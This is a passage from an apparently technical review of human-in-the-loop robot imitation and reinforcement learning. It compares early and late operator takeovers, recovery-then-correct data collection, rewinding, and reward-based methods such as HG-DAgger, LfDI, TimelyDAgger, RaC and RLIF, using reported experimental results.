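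Another problem for the coverage argument is that the operator may wait too long. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that rewinds the robot after a failure, gives the example of a mug that misses its holder and lands on its side, where even a human operator has trouble picking it up with the robot. The run then contains no rescue to copy, though a policy that learns from reward can still use it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that late takeovers might make a policy more robust, as added noise can, but prompt ones still did better in their comparison.

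## Which timing teaches more from the same amount of human data

In the comparison where prompt takeovers did better, Zhu and colleagues trained on the same amount of expert data for each timing rule. Early and late operators could otherwise record very different amounts. Because the amounts were equal, a difference between the trained policies has to come from what the recordings contain.

The robot was Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped body that earns reward for moving forward without falling. It is too difficult for a person to control, so a separate expert policy supplied the corrections. At every step, a program computed the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's,

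c*(s, a) = (π(s) − π*(s))²,

where π is the learner and π* is the expert. The expert took over when the recent total passed the threshold α, so raising α made the takeovers later. Zhu and colleagues then trained HG-DAgger on three datasets, one for each level of delay.

| Delay before takeover | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
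| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

High delay reduced the reward by about a fifth and tripled the termination figure, which reflects runs that end early because the robot falls. The ± values are one standard deviation, so the gap between low and high delay is large compared with the spread. Neighbouring levels overlap somewhat more.

The low-delay expert's data produced the best policy, even though the expert probably also wasted part of its budget. It reacted to disagreement whether or not the robot was about to fall, so some of its takeovers probably interrupted runs that would have turned out fine.

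This result warrants caution because the threshold measures accumulated disagreement, so the three levels don't translate into seconds and high delay may not correspond to the late protocol. The expert is also a trained policy and may be less competent once the body is toppling, which would make late rescues look worse than a good human's. Zhu and colleagues also note that every method they tried gets close to the expert on Humanoid with enough takeovers, so delay may slow learning on this task without limiting how good the policy eventually becomes.

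### Getting more from late takeovers

Operators will sometimes take over late, whatever their instructions. Zhu and colleagues developed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) to use these late takeovers. Like EIL, LfDI learns a cost c(s, a) for each action. To fit that cost to when operators took over, it compares whole stretches of driving according to their lateness ratings.

Suppose an operator at lateness level 3 ended stretch A by taking over, and in another run an operator at level 1 watched stretch B without stepping in. The level 1 operator would have objected to even a minor mistake, so B should have a lower total cost than A. This doesn't follow if the levels are swapped, because a level 3 operator might have tolerated or missed several mistakes in B. LfDI therefore uses a pair only if A ended in a takeover, B did not, and A's level is at least as high as B's.

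Let C_A and C_B be the sums of the learned costs over the two stretches. The model's probability that A costs more is

P(A > B) = e^(C_A) / (e^(C_A) + e^(C_B)).

Training adjusts the cost function to raise this probability for every valid pair. If the two totals are equal, the probability is 0.5 and training pushes the totals apart. If they are already 3.5 and 1, the probability is about 0.92, so training changes them less. Over many pairs, an action that appears mostly in stretches before takeovers, such as drifting out of a lane, should acquire a high cost, while sensible braking should not, because it appears in both kinds of stretch.

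These comparisons only constrain the totals, and many different cost functions could satisfy them. LfDI adds a second source of information by taking an expert action a*, adding random noise ε, and training the cost to equal the size of the noise:

L_expert = (c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

The expert's own action then costs nothing, and actions further from it cost more. With the cost function in place, the policy trains on the sum of two main terms:

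c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖².

The second term is ordinary copying and applies only where the expert acted, while the first applies everywhere, including the states the robot passed through before a late takeover. The policy can therefore learn that drifting is bad even though nobody recorded how to correct it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on more than 2,200 takeovers by people supervising the highway car. The distances below are in the simulator's units, and a failure is a run in which the car crashed or left the road.

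| Training method | Distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI without extra unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Cost from noisy expert actions only | 381 | 84% |
| Cost from comparisons only | 381 | 99% |

LfDI did badly with either source of information alone, so it needs both. It also trained on extra runs that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. HG-DAgger can't use such runs, so the fairer comparison is 50% against 85%, which is still a big improvement. LfDI's car drove slightly more slowly.

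The advantage was smaller on the other roads. At the roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs and HG-DAgger 61%. At the intersection, the two completed about the same share (51% and 52%), but LfDI had fewer failures (40% against 45%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that other cars often blocked the intersection, which limited how well any policy could do.

The driving tests had no prompt takeovers to compare with, but the humanoid study allows a rough estimate of how much of the performance lost to delay LfDI can recover. On the high-delay data, LfDI earned a reward of 3863, which closes about 63% of the gap between HG-DAgger with high delay and HG-DAgger with low delay. Plain HG-DAgger with low delay still did best.

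### Waiting for the error

The second equal-budget experiment seems to favour waiting. In their work on TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues used a simulated robot that opens a drawer, grasps an object and places it. They changed the object's pose so that the policy needed help with the grasp. A simulated expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. Zhao and colleagues then trained copies of the same policy on the data from each takeover step, with the same number of expert actions and the same training settings. Success rose from 42% with an immediate takeover to 78% with one at step 80.

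An immediate takeover is a full demonstration. Each one uses part of the human data on opening the drawer, which the original policy had already learned to do. When the expert takes over at step 80, more of that work is already done, so a larger share of the expert's actions goes to the unfamiliar grasp.

The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit of not taking over long before an error, while Zhu and colleagues measured the harm of waiting after one. In the off-centre drawer run, the first bad action comes at step 40 and a person can see the problem by step 60. Immediate takeover would happen at step 0, before anything has gone wrong. In the humanoid study, even the low-delay expert waits for some disagreement to build up, so it would take over after step 40, and the high-delay expert would act later still.

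Together, the experiments suggest that the best moment to take over is close to the start of the error. An operator on the early protocol takes over about as close to that moment as a person can, because the error isn't visible any sooner. The results from Spencer and colleagues' simulated car are consistent with this, since it learned most from an expert who was neither very eager nor very passive.

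This reading combines results from two very different robots, and it could be wrong for either. Because the takeover came at step 80 regardless of what the robot was doing, the policy may already have gone wrong in some runs and still have been on course in others, so the 78% can't be tied to a specific point before or after the error. Nobody would know in advance that step 80 was a good choice for this task.

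Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, across 15 combinations of task and robot model, gives some evidence about takeover timing. In what appears to be the same drawer task, full demonstrations gave 42% success, late takeovers triggered by the preset failure rule gave 35%, and takeovers timed by TimelyDAgger gave 66%. Success was therefore lower when the expert took over at the start or after a sign of failure than when it took over in between.

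In these simulations, late takeovers did worse than full demonstrations on the same budget of human data in 12 of the 15 combinations. Most of the gaps were small, with a median of 6 percentage points. Average success across all 15 was 49% for full demonstrations and 47% for late takeovers. The averages are this close mainly because of one picking task, where the policy succeeded 0% of the time with full demonstrations and 63% with late takeovers. With a different robot model, success on the same task was 72% with full demonstrations and 35% with late takeovers.

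TimelyDAgger averaged 70% and had the highest success in 13 of the 15. Its software also decided which runs to interrupt, so the average can't be attributed to timing alone. The fixed-step experiment isolates the effect of timing better.

### How much of a recording is useful

To explain these differences, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of each dataset showed the behaviour the policy lacked. They call this the Target-Aligned Supervision Ratio (TASR):

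TASR = expert actions that show the missing behaviour / all expert actions kept for training.

The researchers could identify the missing behaviour because they had created the problem. If they changed the object's pose, for example, the policy needed new examples of grasping. They marked that part of the task by hand in successful reference recordings. Software then matched each new recording to a reference, allowing for differences in speed. An expert action counted if it matched a point inside the marked part and the robot's state was close enough to the reference.

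To see how timing affects the ratio, suppose a task takes 200 steps, the policy can't do steps 80 to 120, and the budget is 6,000 expert actions. After taking over, the expert keeps control until the task ends, as in TimelyDAgger.

| Takeover | Actions per segment | Segments | Useful actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 200 | 30 | 1,200 | 20% |
| Step 80, where the error starts | 120 | 50 | 2,000 | 33% |
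| Step 85, with 5 steps of undoing | 125 | 48 | 1,920 | 32% |
| Step 110, with 30 steps of undoing | 150 | 40 | At most 1,600 | 27% |
| Step 110, continuing without undoing | 90 | 66 | 660 | 11% |

A prompt takeover at step 85 loses very little compared with a perfectly timed one. At step 110, the result depends on what the expert does next. If the expert goes back and performs the missing part from the beginning, the recording is still more useful than a full demonstration. The figure of 1,600 is a maximum because the expert may restart partway through the missing part or approach it from a position that doesn't match the reference. If the expert continues from where the robot is, they perform only the last 10 steps of the missing part, and the ratio falls well below that of a full demonstration.

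The measured ratios for the drawer task with the changed grasp follow a similar pattern, at 25% for full demonstrations, 13% for late takeovers and 37% for TimelyDAgger. The late expert must have either skipped part of the grasp or spent a long time on repairs. Late takeovers had a lower ratio than full demonstrations in 10 of the 15 combinations.

False alarms could cancel the early operator's advantage. In the example, taking over at step 85 yields 1,920 useful actions, against 1,600 at step 110. Suppose the policy can sometimes do the difficult part by itself and learns nothing new from recordings of those runs. If the early operator interrupts such runs more than one time in six, and the late operator never does, the late operator collects more useful actions. In the earlier example of the wobbling gripper, 70 of 100 early takeovers were needless, far above that limit. Early takeovers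 therefore teach more from the same amount of human data only when visible deviations usually lead to failure, or when the operator can tell which ones will.

The ratio is a reasonable guide to how well a policy will do after training. Zhao and colleagues ranked their four ways of collecting data by ratio and by success, and the average rank correlation was 0.72. However, each ranking has only four entries, and TimelyDAgger came first on both measures in most of them, which makes the agreement look stronger. When only late takeovers and full demonstrations are compared, the method with the higher ratio also had the higher success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations. In three of the four exceptions, the ratios differed by less than two points and the success rates by less than ten.

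The remaining exception was a cube-stacking task. Late takeovers and full demonstrations had almost the same ratio (54% and 55%), but the policy succeeded 76% of the time when trained on late takeovers and 58% when trained on full demonstrations. Something in the late recordings that the ratio doesn't measure seems to have helped the policy.

One possible explanation is that the operator has to undo the robot's mistakes. The steps that back the robot out of a mistake lie outside the marked part of the task or too far from the reference, so they add to the total without counting as useful. Advocates of recovery data would argue that these steps are useful. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which trains robots on failures and corrections, reports that policies recovered better as the density of recovery data increased.

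Li and colleagues found both a benefit and a cost to training on human recoveries. They trained one policy on recoveries and gave another more training on the original demonstrations, with the same number of updates. When started from failures that neither had trained on, the first policy succeeded 51.9% of the time on the three easier difficulty levels, compared with 22.5% for the second. The recovery recordings also showed the rest of the task from unusual positions, so the gain can't all be attributed to learning to undo failures.

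After training on recoveries, the policy succeeded in only 14.0% of runs from normal starts, down from 43.9%. Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the policy copying slower movements from the operator's controller, which often made it run out of time. The value of undoing therefore depends on how often the robot will get into trouble. A ratio that gave undoing partial credit, in proportion to how often a deployed robot would need it, would be fairer to late takeovers.

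### What counts as the same amount

Both equal-budget experiments count the expert's actions but not the time a person watches the robot before taking over. In the 6,000-action example, including that time makes taking over at step 80 no more efficient than giving full demonstrations. Taking over at step 80 requires 50 runs of 200 steps each, so the operator watches or steers for 10,000 steps and records 2,000 useful actions, or 20% of the steps. Full demonstrations take 6,000 steps and yield 1,200 useful actions, also 20%. The percentages match because each run lasts 200 steps and contains the missing part once, whoever is in control.

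Perfectly timed takeovers are therefore better than full demonstrations only if watching takes less effort than steering, or if software does the watching. They are still better than late takeovers. If the operator takes over at step 110 and undoes the error, each run lasts 260 steps, so 40 runs take 10,400 steps and yield at most 1,600 useful actions, or 15% of the total.

Failed takeovers also use up the operator's time. Zhao and colleagues assumed that their simulated expert could complete the task from every state where it took over. Li and colleagues' human operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts and spent 14.0 hours in control of the robot. At 20 steps a second, the accepted recoveries add up to about 11.5 hours, so nearly a fifth of the operator's control time produced no training data. An operator who always waited until just before the last recoverable state would probably lose more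 time to failed takeovers.

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compared takeovers with full demonstrations, using real robots and human operators. They trained two-armed robots on seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box, with 30 demonstrations per task. They then trained one set of policies on ten more full demonstrations per task. Another set learned from takeovers in ten successful runs per task, with retraining after the first five. The operators decided for themselves when to take over and when to hand back control.

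Average success rose from 30.9% for the original policies to 68.6% with the takeovers and 56.0% with the extra demonstrations. The takeovers' higher average is more convincing because they required less steering, about 180 seconds per task against 466 for the demonstrations. However, they had higher success rates on only four of the seven tasks. The takeover method also benefited from a second round, in which operators corrected the mistakes of an already improved policy, and the totals exclude time spent on unsuccessful runs.

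As with the rice-scooping robot, these operators may have done better than the simulated late takeovers because they acted earlier, but there is no record of how late they took over. They also handed control back during the run, whereas the simulated expert always finished the task. Tang and Zhi argue that an operator who keeps control for too long records behaviour the policy already has, and that this dilutes the correction.

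In the budget example, an expert who takes over at step 80 and hands back control at step 120 uses 40 actions, all of them useful. An expert who takes over at step 110, undoes 30 steps, performs the missing part and then hands back control uses 70 actions, of which 40 (57%) are useful. That is still a larger share than the 33% for an expert who takes over at the ideal time but keeps control to the end.

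## What the operator does after taking over

In the 6,000-action example, going back to redo the missing part could more than double a late operator's useful actions, while taking over at step 85 instead of step 110 increased useful actions by only about a fifth. If real tasks are similar, telling operators what to do after taking over may matter more than telling them when to do it.

RaC, the method from Hu and colleagues, requires an operator who takes over to first drive the robot back to a familiar state and then complete the current step of the task. The episode must then end, even if later steps remain.

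### Going back before going on

Suppose the operator takes over at time t. Hu and colleagues call a run of human actions a recovery segment if it ends in a state like those the original demonstrations visited before t, and a correction segment if it ends in a state like those they visited after t. At the drawer, letting go of the handle and backing away is a recovery, and grasping the middle of the handle and pulling the drawer open is a correction.

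Taken literally, the definition misclassifies operator actions in slow runs. A robot might stall in front of the handle until step 180, by which time most demonstrators would have nearly opened the drawer. If the operator then takes over and grasps the handle, the grasp counts as a recovery because it ends in a state that the demonstrations visited before step 180, even though it moves the task forward. Task progress is probably a better measure than elapsed time.

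Operators also need to know which states are familiar to the robot. Hu and colleagues overlaid a heatmap on the overhead camera view to show where the grippers had most often been during the demonstrations. When the robot failed to scoop up a burger, for example, the operator moved the spatula back into the marked area and tried again. The map shows only gripper positions, so the operator still has to judge whether the burger's position is familiar.

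Under the recover-then-correct rule, early and late takeovers produce similar corrections. The operator returns the gripper to the centre line, grasps the handle and pulls, whether they take over at step 65 or step 125 of the drawer run. Most of the difference is in the recovery, which might take 10 steps after the early takeover and 40 after the late one.

Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier for the robot to learn than pushing on. To put a shirt on a hanger, the robot can start from almost any arrangement with the shirt on the table and the hanger above it, but very few arrangements count as a correctly inserted hanger. A robot that backs out has many acceptable places to go, so it needs less precision and should need fewer examples. Going back can undo progress, however, which looks wasteful by the standards of ordinary imitation learning, where the expert shows the best way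 to finish. The supervision ratio from the TimelyDAgger experiments doesn't count any benefit from going back either.

The argument is weaker when a task has few acceptable starting points. A robot that has half-inserted a connector at an angle may need as much precision to withdraw it safely as to insert it. Going back also helps little if the failed attempt has changed the scene, for instance by bunching up the shirt.

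### What another attempt is worth

A robot that can back out of a failure can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the policy has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 75% with two attempts and 87.5% with three. Each extra attempt halves the chance that it never succeeds, but the policy has not become any better at the difficult step.

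This assumes that the robot always gets back to a good starting point. If it manages that with probability q, the chance of success within three attempts is

p + p(1 − p)q + p(1 − p)²q².

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt and, after a failure, an 80% chance of recovering so that it can try again. With up to three attempts, its overall chance of success is 78%. If its chance of recovering is only 50%, its overall chance of success is about 66%, so retrying adds about 16 percentage points instead of 28. Recovery data is useful here because it raises the robot's chance of recovering.

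Independence between retries is a stronger assumption. Suppose the robot always opens drawers with round handles and never opens drawers with flat ones, and half the drawers have each kind. Its success rate is 50% however often it retries. Real policies probably fall between this case and full independence. Policies in *RoboRecover* seldom recovered from off-course states caused by their own failures, which suggests that many mistakes repeat. Returning the robot to a slightly different position each time may help, since the policy then sees a different image and may act differently.

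Retries also take time. In simulation, Hu and colleagues found that successful runs by RaC policies were generally longer than those by policies trained on full demonstrations or with HG-DAgger. The extra seconds hardly matter when a robot is hanging a shirt at home, but they may matter on a production line.

### RaC's results

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt successfully in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues report 48 successes, or 80%, in a published recording of a full 60-trial evaluation.

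RaC compares its 78.3% success rate with that of ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system that reached 75% on a similar task after training on 5,345 demonstrations, or 89 hours of data at about a minute each. The success rates are indistinguishable, since the 95% interval around 78.3% runs from roughly 66% to 87%, but RaC used far less data. The two systems used different robots and policies, though, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction in data came from RaC's rules.

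The comparison on their own robot is more informative. RaC needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to reach the same performance on shirt hanging. It also consistently did better than HG-DAgger, which did better than full demonstrations for the same amount of human data. HG-DAgger follows neither of RaC's rules, so its worse performance on the real tasks could come from lacking either one.

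Hu and colleagues tested the rules separately in a simulated assembly task. Without the recover-then-correct rule, operators mostly continued the task from wherever the robot was. Their recordings had three to ten correction frames per recovery frame, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. With the rule, the recordings had one or two correction frames per recovery frame. Recovery is also rare in ordinary robot data. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public dataset of robot demonstrations, 3.68% of episodes contained a recovery, while 16.58% contained a correction.

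These ratios depend partly on when the operator takes over. If a correction at the drawer takes 80 steps, a 10-step recovery after an early takeover gives a ratio of 1 to 8, while a 40-step recovery after a late one gives 1 to 2, even if both operators follow the rule. RaC's nearly balanced data therefore suggests that its operators often had a fair amount to undo, although they may also have backed up further than necessary.

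In simulation, performance also improved faster with additional data when the episode ended after the takeover than when the robot carried on, even without the recover-then-correct rule. Hu and colleagues suggest that when the robot carries on, later steps start from situations that the human helped to create and that the robot may never reach alone. If a person neatly centres a shirt on its hanger, the robot practises hanging up a neater shirt than it will usually have. Ending the episode concentrates data collection on the step that went wrong, but someone has to reset the scene more often, and a data budget measured in frames doesn't include that work. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, a guide for its robot-learning software, adopts the recover-then-correct rule but lets the policy resume afterwards.

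As RaC policies improved over successive rounds of training, their successful runs contained more recoveries. Hu and colleagues report a linear relationship between the average number of recoveries and the success rate. The later policies had also seen more corrections and more data overall, so this relationship doesn't prove that retrying caused the improvement. But it fits the retry argument, and videos show robots failing to insert the hanger several times before succeeding.

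RaC gives good evidence that operators should not simply continue the task from an unfamiliar state, but it can't show whether they should have taken over earlier or later, because none of these experiments varied the time of takeover.

### Rewinding the robot

Software can also return the robot to an earlier state. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the operator steps in when the policy has failed or is about to fail. The robot stores its states from the last three seconds, and the operator can press a button to return it to one of them. The operator then demonstrates what the robot should have done from there.

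The drawer robot takes 60 steps in three seconds. An operator who takes over at step 125 can therefore put the arm back where it was at step 65, when an operator on the early protocol would have taken over. The recording then shows a small move to the right and a proper grasp.

Rewinding removes much of the conflict between the two protocols. A late operator has already seen whether the robot will correct itself, and after a rewind can still record the small correction an early operator would have given. However, the operator spends longer watching, and the robot has to survive the extra steps.

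Wang and colleagues tested Genie Centurion on four real tasks: assembling a sandwich, inserting a connector, heating food in a microwave and typing. Each score is an average over ten trials, with partial credit. Genie Centurion's final scores averaged 0.93, compared with 0.38 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.53 for demonstrations in which someone deliberately disrupted the task. On average, Genie Centurion needed 44.5% as many frames as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance.

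Rewinding doesn't account for all of the improvement. In a separate test on the sandwich task, Wang and colleagues compared rewinding with taking over directly from the failed state. They started with two policies, one with a 20% success rate and one with 80%.

| Starting policy | Score after direct takeovers | Score after rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% success | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% success | 0.84 | 0.91 |

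Direct takeovers worked better for the weak policy, and rewinding worked better for the strong one. The main results also give a score of 0.69 for the sandwich task after the first round, which suggests that operators took over directly in that round. For typing, they increased the use of rewinding only in the final round. Much of the advantage over ordinary demonstrations may therefore come from recording corrections to the robot's own mistakes, with or without a rewind.

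Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that a weak policy fails often and so benefits from examples of recovery. A strong policy benefits more from clean first attempts, and recordings of rescues mostly add detours. The formula for the drawer's failure rate, d(1 − r), supports the point about weak policies. If the robot makes a bad grasp in 80% of runs, raising its recovery rate r from zero to 50% prevents 40 failures per 100 runs. If it makes a bad grasp in 20% of runs, the same improvement prevents only 10.

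This test is also indirect evidence about takeover timing, because a rewound correction resembles an early takeover and a direct correction from a failed state resembles a late one. If these comparisons hold, operators should record some late corrections while the policy is weak and move towards early ones as it improves. However, the test covered only one task, and a gap of 0.07 from ten trials could easily be chance. The gap of 0.19 for the weak policy is more convincing.

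Genie Centurion's software rewinds the robot automatically, but the policy trains only on the operator's actions, so the rewind gives it no examples of backing up. Hu and colleagues have RaC's operators drive the robot back by hand so that the policy learns that motion. Automatic rewinding saves human effort during data collection, but to retry the same way after deployment, the robot will need the rewind software and something to trigger it.

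*ARMADA* provides further evidence that rewinding helps. Its policies improved substantially more when the system rewound the robot than when it did not. The system raised success by an average of 25.9% over three rounds, more than four times the gain from Sirius, which does not rewind. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, including how they detect failures.

A simulated experiment in *RoboRecover* measured how much a policy gains from starting earlier, without any retraining. The paper's best policy made five attempts at each of 200 off-course scenarios. Starting 30 steps earlier raised its success rate from 64.4% to 74.0%. When another trained controller instead took over at the off-course point for 30 steps and then returned control, the success rate was 71.2%. Going back therefore worked about as well as correcting from the off-course point, although the correction had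 the help of a controller trained on other policies' successful recoveries. When software chose when to intervene, success rose to 77.0% for going back and 75.5% for the correction.

The improvement from 64.4% to 74.0% is smaller than independent retries would suggest, and about a quarter of attempts from the earlier state still failed. Thirty steps may not have been far enough back in some runs, and in others the policy probably repeated its mistake. Going back also had an advantage in the experiment that it would lack on a real robot, because the simulator returned both the arm and the objects to their earlier positions.

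### What rewinding cannot undo

Rewinding a physical robot doesn't undo changes to its surroundings. If the drawer has already twisted slightly in its runners by step 125, returning the arm to its position at step 65 doesn't straighten the drawer. The operator then demonstrates an approach to a crooked drawer, a situation the policy would rarely encounter so early in a run.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot whose grip slips while turning the cap on a vial. The threads may be partly disengaged, and moving the arm back won't screw the cap back on. The survey recommends supporting the vial and finding out what has changed before trying anything else. If the robot has mixed the wrong reagent into a sample, no movement will separate them, so it has to check before pouring.

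Rewinding is most useful when the failure has mainly affected the robot. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from failed manipulation, describes arms that end up twisted or near the edge of their reach while the objects have barely moved. Restoring the arm's earlier pose should fix most of the problem. When an object has fallen over or turned around, the old approach may no longer work, and the robot has to plan a new one.

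Other changes put an object or the robot itself beyond recovery. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which tests robots that learn without anyone resetting the scene, models five kinds:

- an object falls off the table and out of reach;
- excessive force or speed burns out a motor;
- an item drops into a gap that neither of two arms can reach;
- loose grains scatter too widely to gather up;
- the robot does things in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it.

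A small difference can make a change irreversible. In the benchmark, the tape can range from easy to peel off to permanent. A person can also undo some changes that the robot can't, for example by picking an object up from the floor. How late the operator can take over therefore depends on whether someone is nearby and willing to reset the scene.

An operator who drives the robot back by hand can sometimes repair the scene on the way, for instance by standing a fallen bottle upright with the gripper. RaC's recovery segments can include such a repair, which a three-second rewind can't make. But the operator still has to work with the robot's grippers, which can be awkward, as with the fallen mug in *ARMADA*.

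### Keeping the original skill

A policy that has learned to recover can become worse at the ordinary task, as happened in FailPoint-X, the benchmark from Li and colleagues. For each failure, the simulator was restored to ten random frames within the annotated interval, and a person finished the task from each one. The operator therefore did not choose when the takeover began, and was not instructed to return to a familiar state first.

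Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the policy on equal parts recoveries and demonstrations, using the same number of updates as for the copies trained on either alone. The table shows success from failed states at the three easier difficulty levels and from normal starts at all five. The main time limit was 60 seconds, and the strict limit was 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration.

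| Further training | From failed states | From normal starts | Normal starts, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Recoveries only | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Half recoveries, half demonstrations | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Training on recoveries alone cut success from normal starts by 32.3 percentage points compared with further training on demonstrations. It improved success from failed states, including failures that the original policy never escaped in three attempts. On 154 such held-out failures, the recovery-trained policy succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the policy trained further on demonstrations.

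Success from normal starts is the better measure of how useful the robot is, because it includes runs in which the robot makes a mistake and recovers. In five of the ten task groups, the recovery-trained policy never succeeded from a normal start.

Mixing in demonstrations nearly doubled success from normal starts, from 14.0% to 27.5%, but lowered recovery by 6.7 points. Success from normal starts was still well below the original 43.9%. Under the strict limit, mixing helped by only about two points, so the demonstrations had restored some of the policy's ability to finish but little of its speed.

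Part of the loss comes from the operator's slow movements, which the policy copied. The policy trained only on recoveries succeeded 61 times from normal starts, but 59 of those successes came after the strict limit. An operator who moved at the speed of the demonstrations might have done less damage. The figures come from one operator in simulation and one training run per method, so they are a reason for caution about training on recoveries, not a general estimate of the loss.

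RaC trained on a broader mixture of data than FailPoint-X did, combining full demonstrations, the operators' recoveries and corrections, and runs that the robot completed by itself. Its operators also used virtual-reality controllers throughout. Either difference could help explain why RaC's policies improved from normal starts while FailPoint-X's got worse.

A smaller study shows that recovery data can help with the ordinary task. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, used an AI agent in place of a human operator. The agent examined the policy's failures in simulation, restored an earlier state, and controlled the robot through a short repair. A second check scored each action, and only continuous stretches of good actions went into training. This could keep a sensible retreat in the data while removing the clumsy approach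 before it.

After training on these stretches together with the original data, the policy succeeded in 88 of 100 normal runs, compared with 78 for a policy given the same number of extra updates on the original data alone. With a different policy and task, adding 26 recovery segments raised successes from 102 to 112 out of 130. Neither difference is conclusive alone, since each is less than two standard errors, but both are in the opposite direction from the FailPoint-X result. Zhang's recordings were short and filtered for quality, while Li and colleagues used whole recoveries that ran to the end of the task. This difference probably matters at least as much as mixing in the original data.

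Including the original demonstrations in the training data doesn't reliably prevent unnecessary recovery motions. Jiang and colleagues trained policies on five correction episodes alongside all the original demonstrations, and those policies still made 214 unnecessary recovery motions. Even a few correction episodes can evidently change how a robot behaves in ordinary runs.

*Recova* (2026) trains one policy to do the task and another to recover from failures, each on its own dataset. Human recoveries are used to train only the recovery policy, as are the robot's own recoveries if a check confirms that they restored the scene. When the robot meets a failure that no existing recovery instruction covers, a person demonstrates a new recovery. Separating the datasets keeps slow or roundabout recoveries out of the task policy's training data, but the system has to recognise when to switch policies.

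## Whether the robot copies the operator or learns from reward

HG-DAgger discards the actions the robot took before a takeover, but a policy that learns from reward can train on them, so a late takeover wastes less data.

### How four methods would store one run

Suppose the operator takes over the drawer run at step 125, then spends 40 steps backing out of the bad grasp and 80 opening the drawer. The recording contains 125 steps by the robot and 120 by the operator. HG-DAgger keeps only the operator's 120. *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a guide to training a robot arm with RLinf's current software, describes a setup that also saves only the operator's steps.

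Three reinforcement learning methods keep all 245 steps but attach different rewards to them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats the takeover itself as a penalty. HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*) gives a reward when an image classifier recognises that the task is finished. SiLRI (Zhao and colleagues, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*) rewards success, gives a small penalty at all other steps, and also copies the operator.

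| Method | The robot's 125 steps | The operator's 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Kept as actions to copy |
| RLIF | Reward of 0, except −1 on the last step | Reward of 0 |
| HIL-SERL | Reward of 0 | Reward of 0 until the drawer is open, then a positive reward |
| SiLRI | −0.05 per step | −0.05 per step until the drawer is open, then 10; also copied |

The methods that learn from reward still have to work out which steps were at fault. HIL-SERL learns a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it predicts after action a in state s, and repeatedly moves that prediction towards

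r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. One failed run is weak evidence about the mistake at step 40. Over many runs, drifting left leads to an open drawer less often than a straight approach does, so its predicted value falls.

### The takeover as a penalty

RLIF is based on the idea that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo and colleagues penalise the action just before the takeover, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which people step in, instead of copying a last-moment rescue like the swerve away from the tree. The takeover can therefore provide a useful signal even when the operator steers badly.

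A late takeover weakens that signal. An action k steps before the penalised one receives a penalty of γᵏ, and Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If the operator takes over at step 65, a mistake at step 40 is 24 steps before the penalised action and receives a penalty of 0.79. If the operator waits until step 125, the gap is 84 steps and the penalty is 0.43. With γ at 0.97, the penalties would be 0.48 and 0.08. Unlike EIL, though, RLIF has no fixed window that the mistake can fall outside.

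Discounting also makes a late takeover look better than an early one. Measured from the start of the run, the penalty is 0.53 for a takeover at step 65 and 0.29 for one at step 125. If two approaches both fail, RLIF would favour the one the operator interrupts later. If the operator misses the last recoverable state and never takes over, every step of the jammed run has a reward of 0, the same as in a perfect run. An operator on the late protocol would therefore have to register a takeover even when it was too late to help.

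Luo and colleagues did not vary the delay, but in simulation they varied how well the expert judged when to take over. One program steered during takeovers, which were triggered when a separate value estimate rated that program's action sufficiently better than the robot's. On a two-legged walking task, they used a steering program that scored only about 20 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. The RLIF policy scored 103 with the most accurate value estimate, 67 with a middling one and 34 with a poor one. With an accurate estimate, RLIF could therefore far outperform the steering program it trained with.

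HG-DAgger scored only 12 with the same steering program, but its takeovers depended on how far the robot's action differed from the weak expert's, not on the accurate judge. When takeovers came at random, RLIF and HG-DAgger both averaged 67 on the walking task across three levels of expert. RLIF averaged 35 and HG-DAgger 38 on a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, although RLIF was well ahead on a hopping task. Much of RLIF's advantage therefore seems to come from well-judged takeovers.

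Its theoretical guarantee also depends on the operator's tolerance:

shortfall ≤ min(G_judge, G_expert) + δε / (1 − γ).

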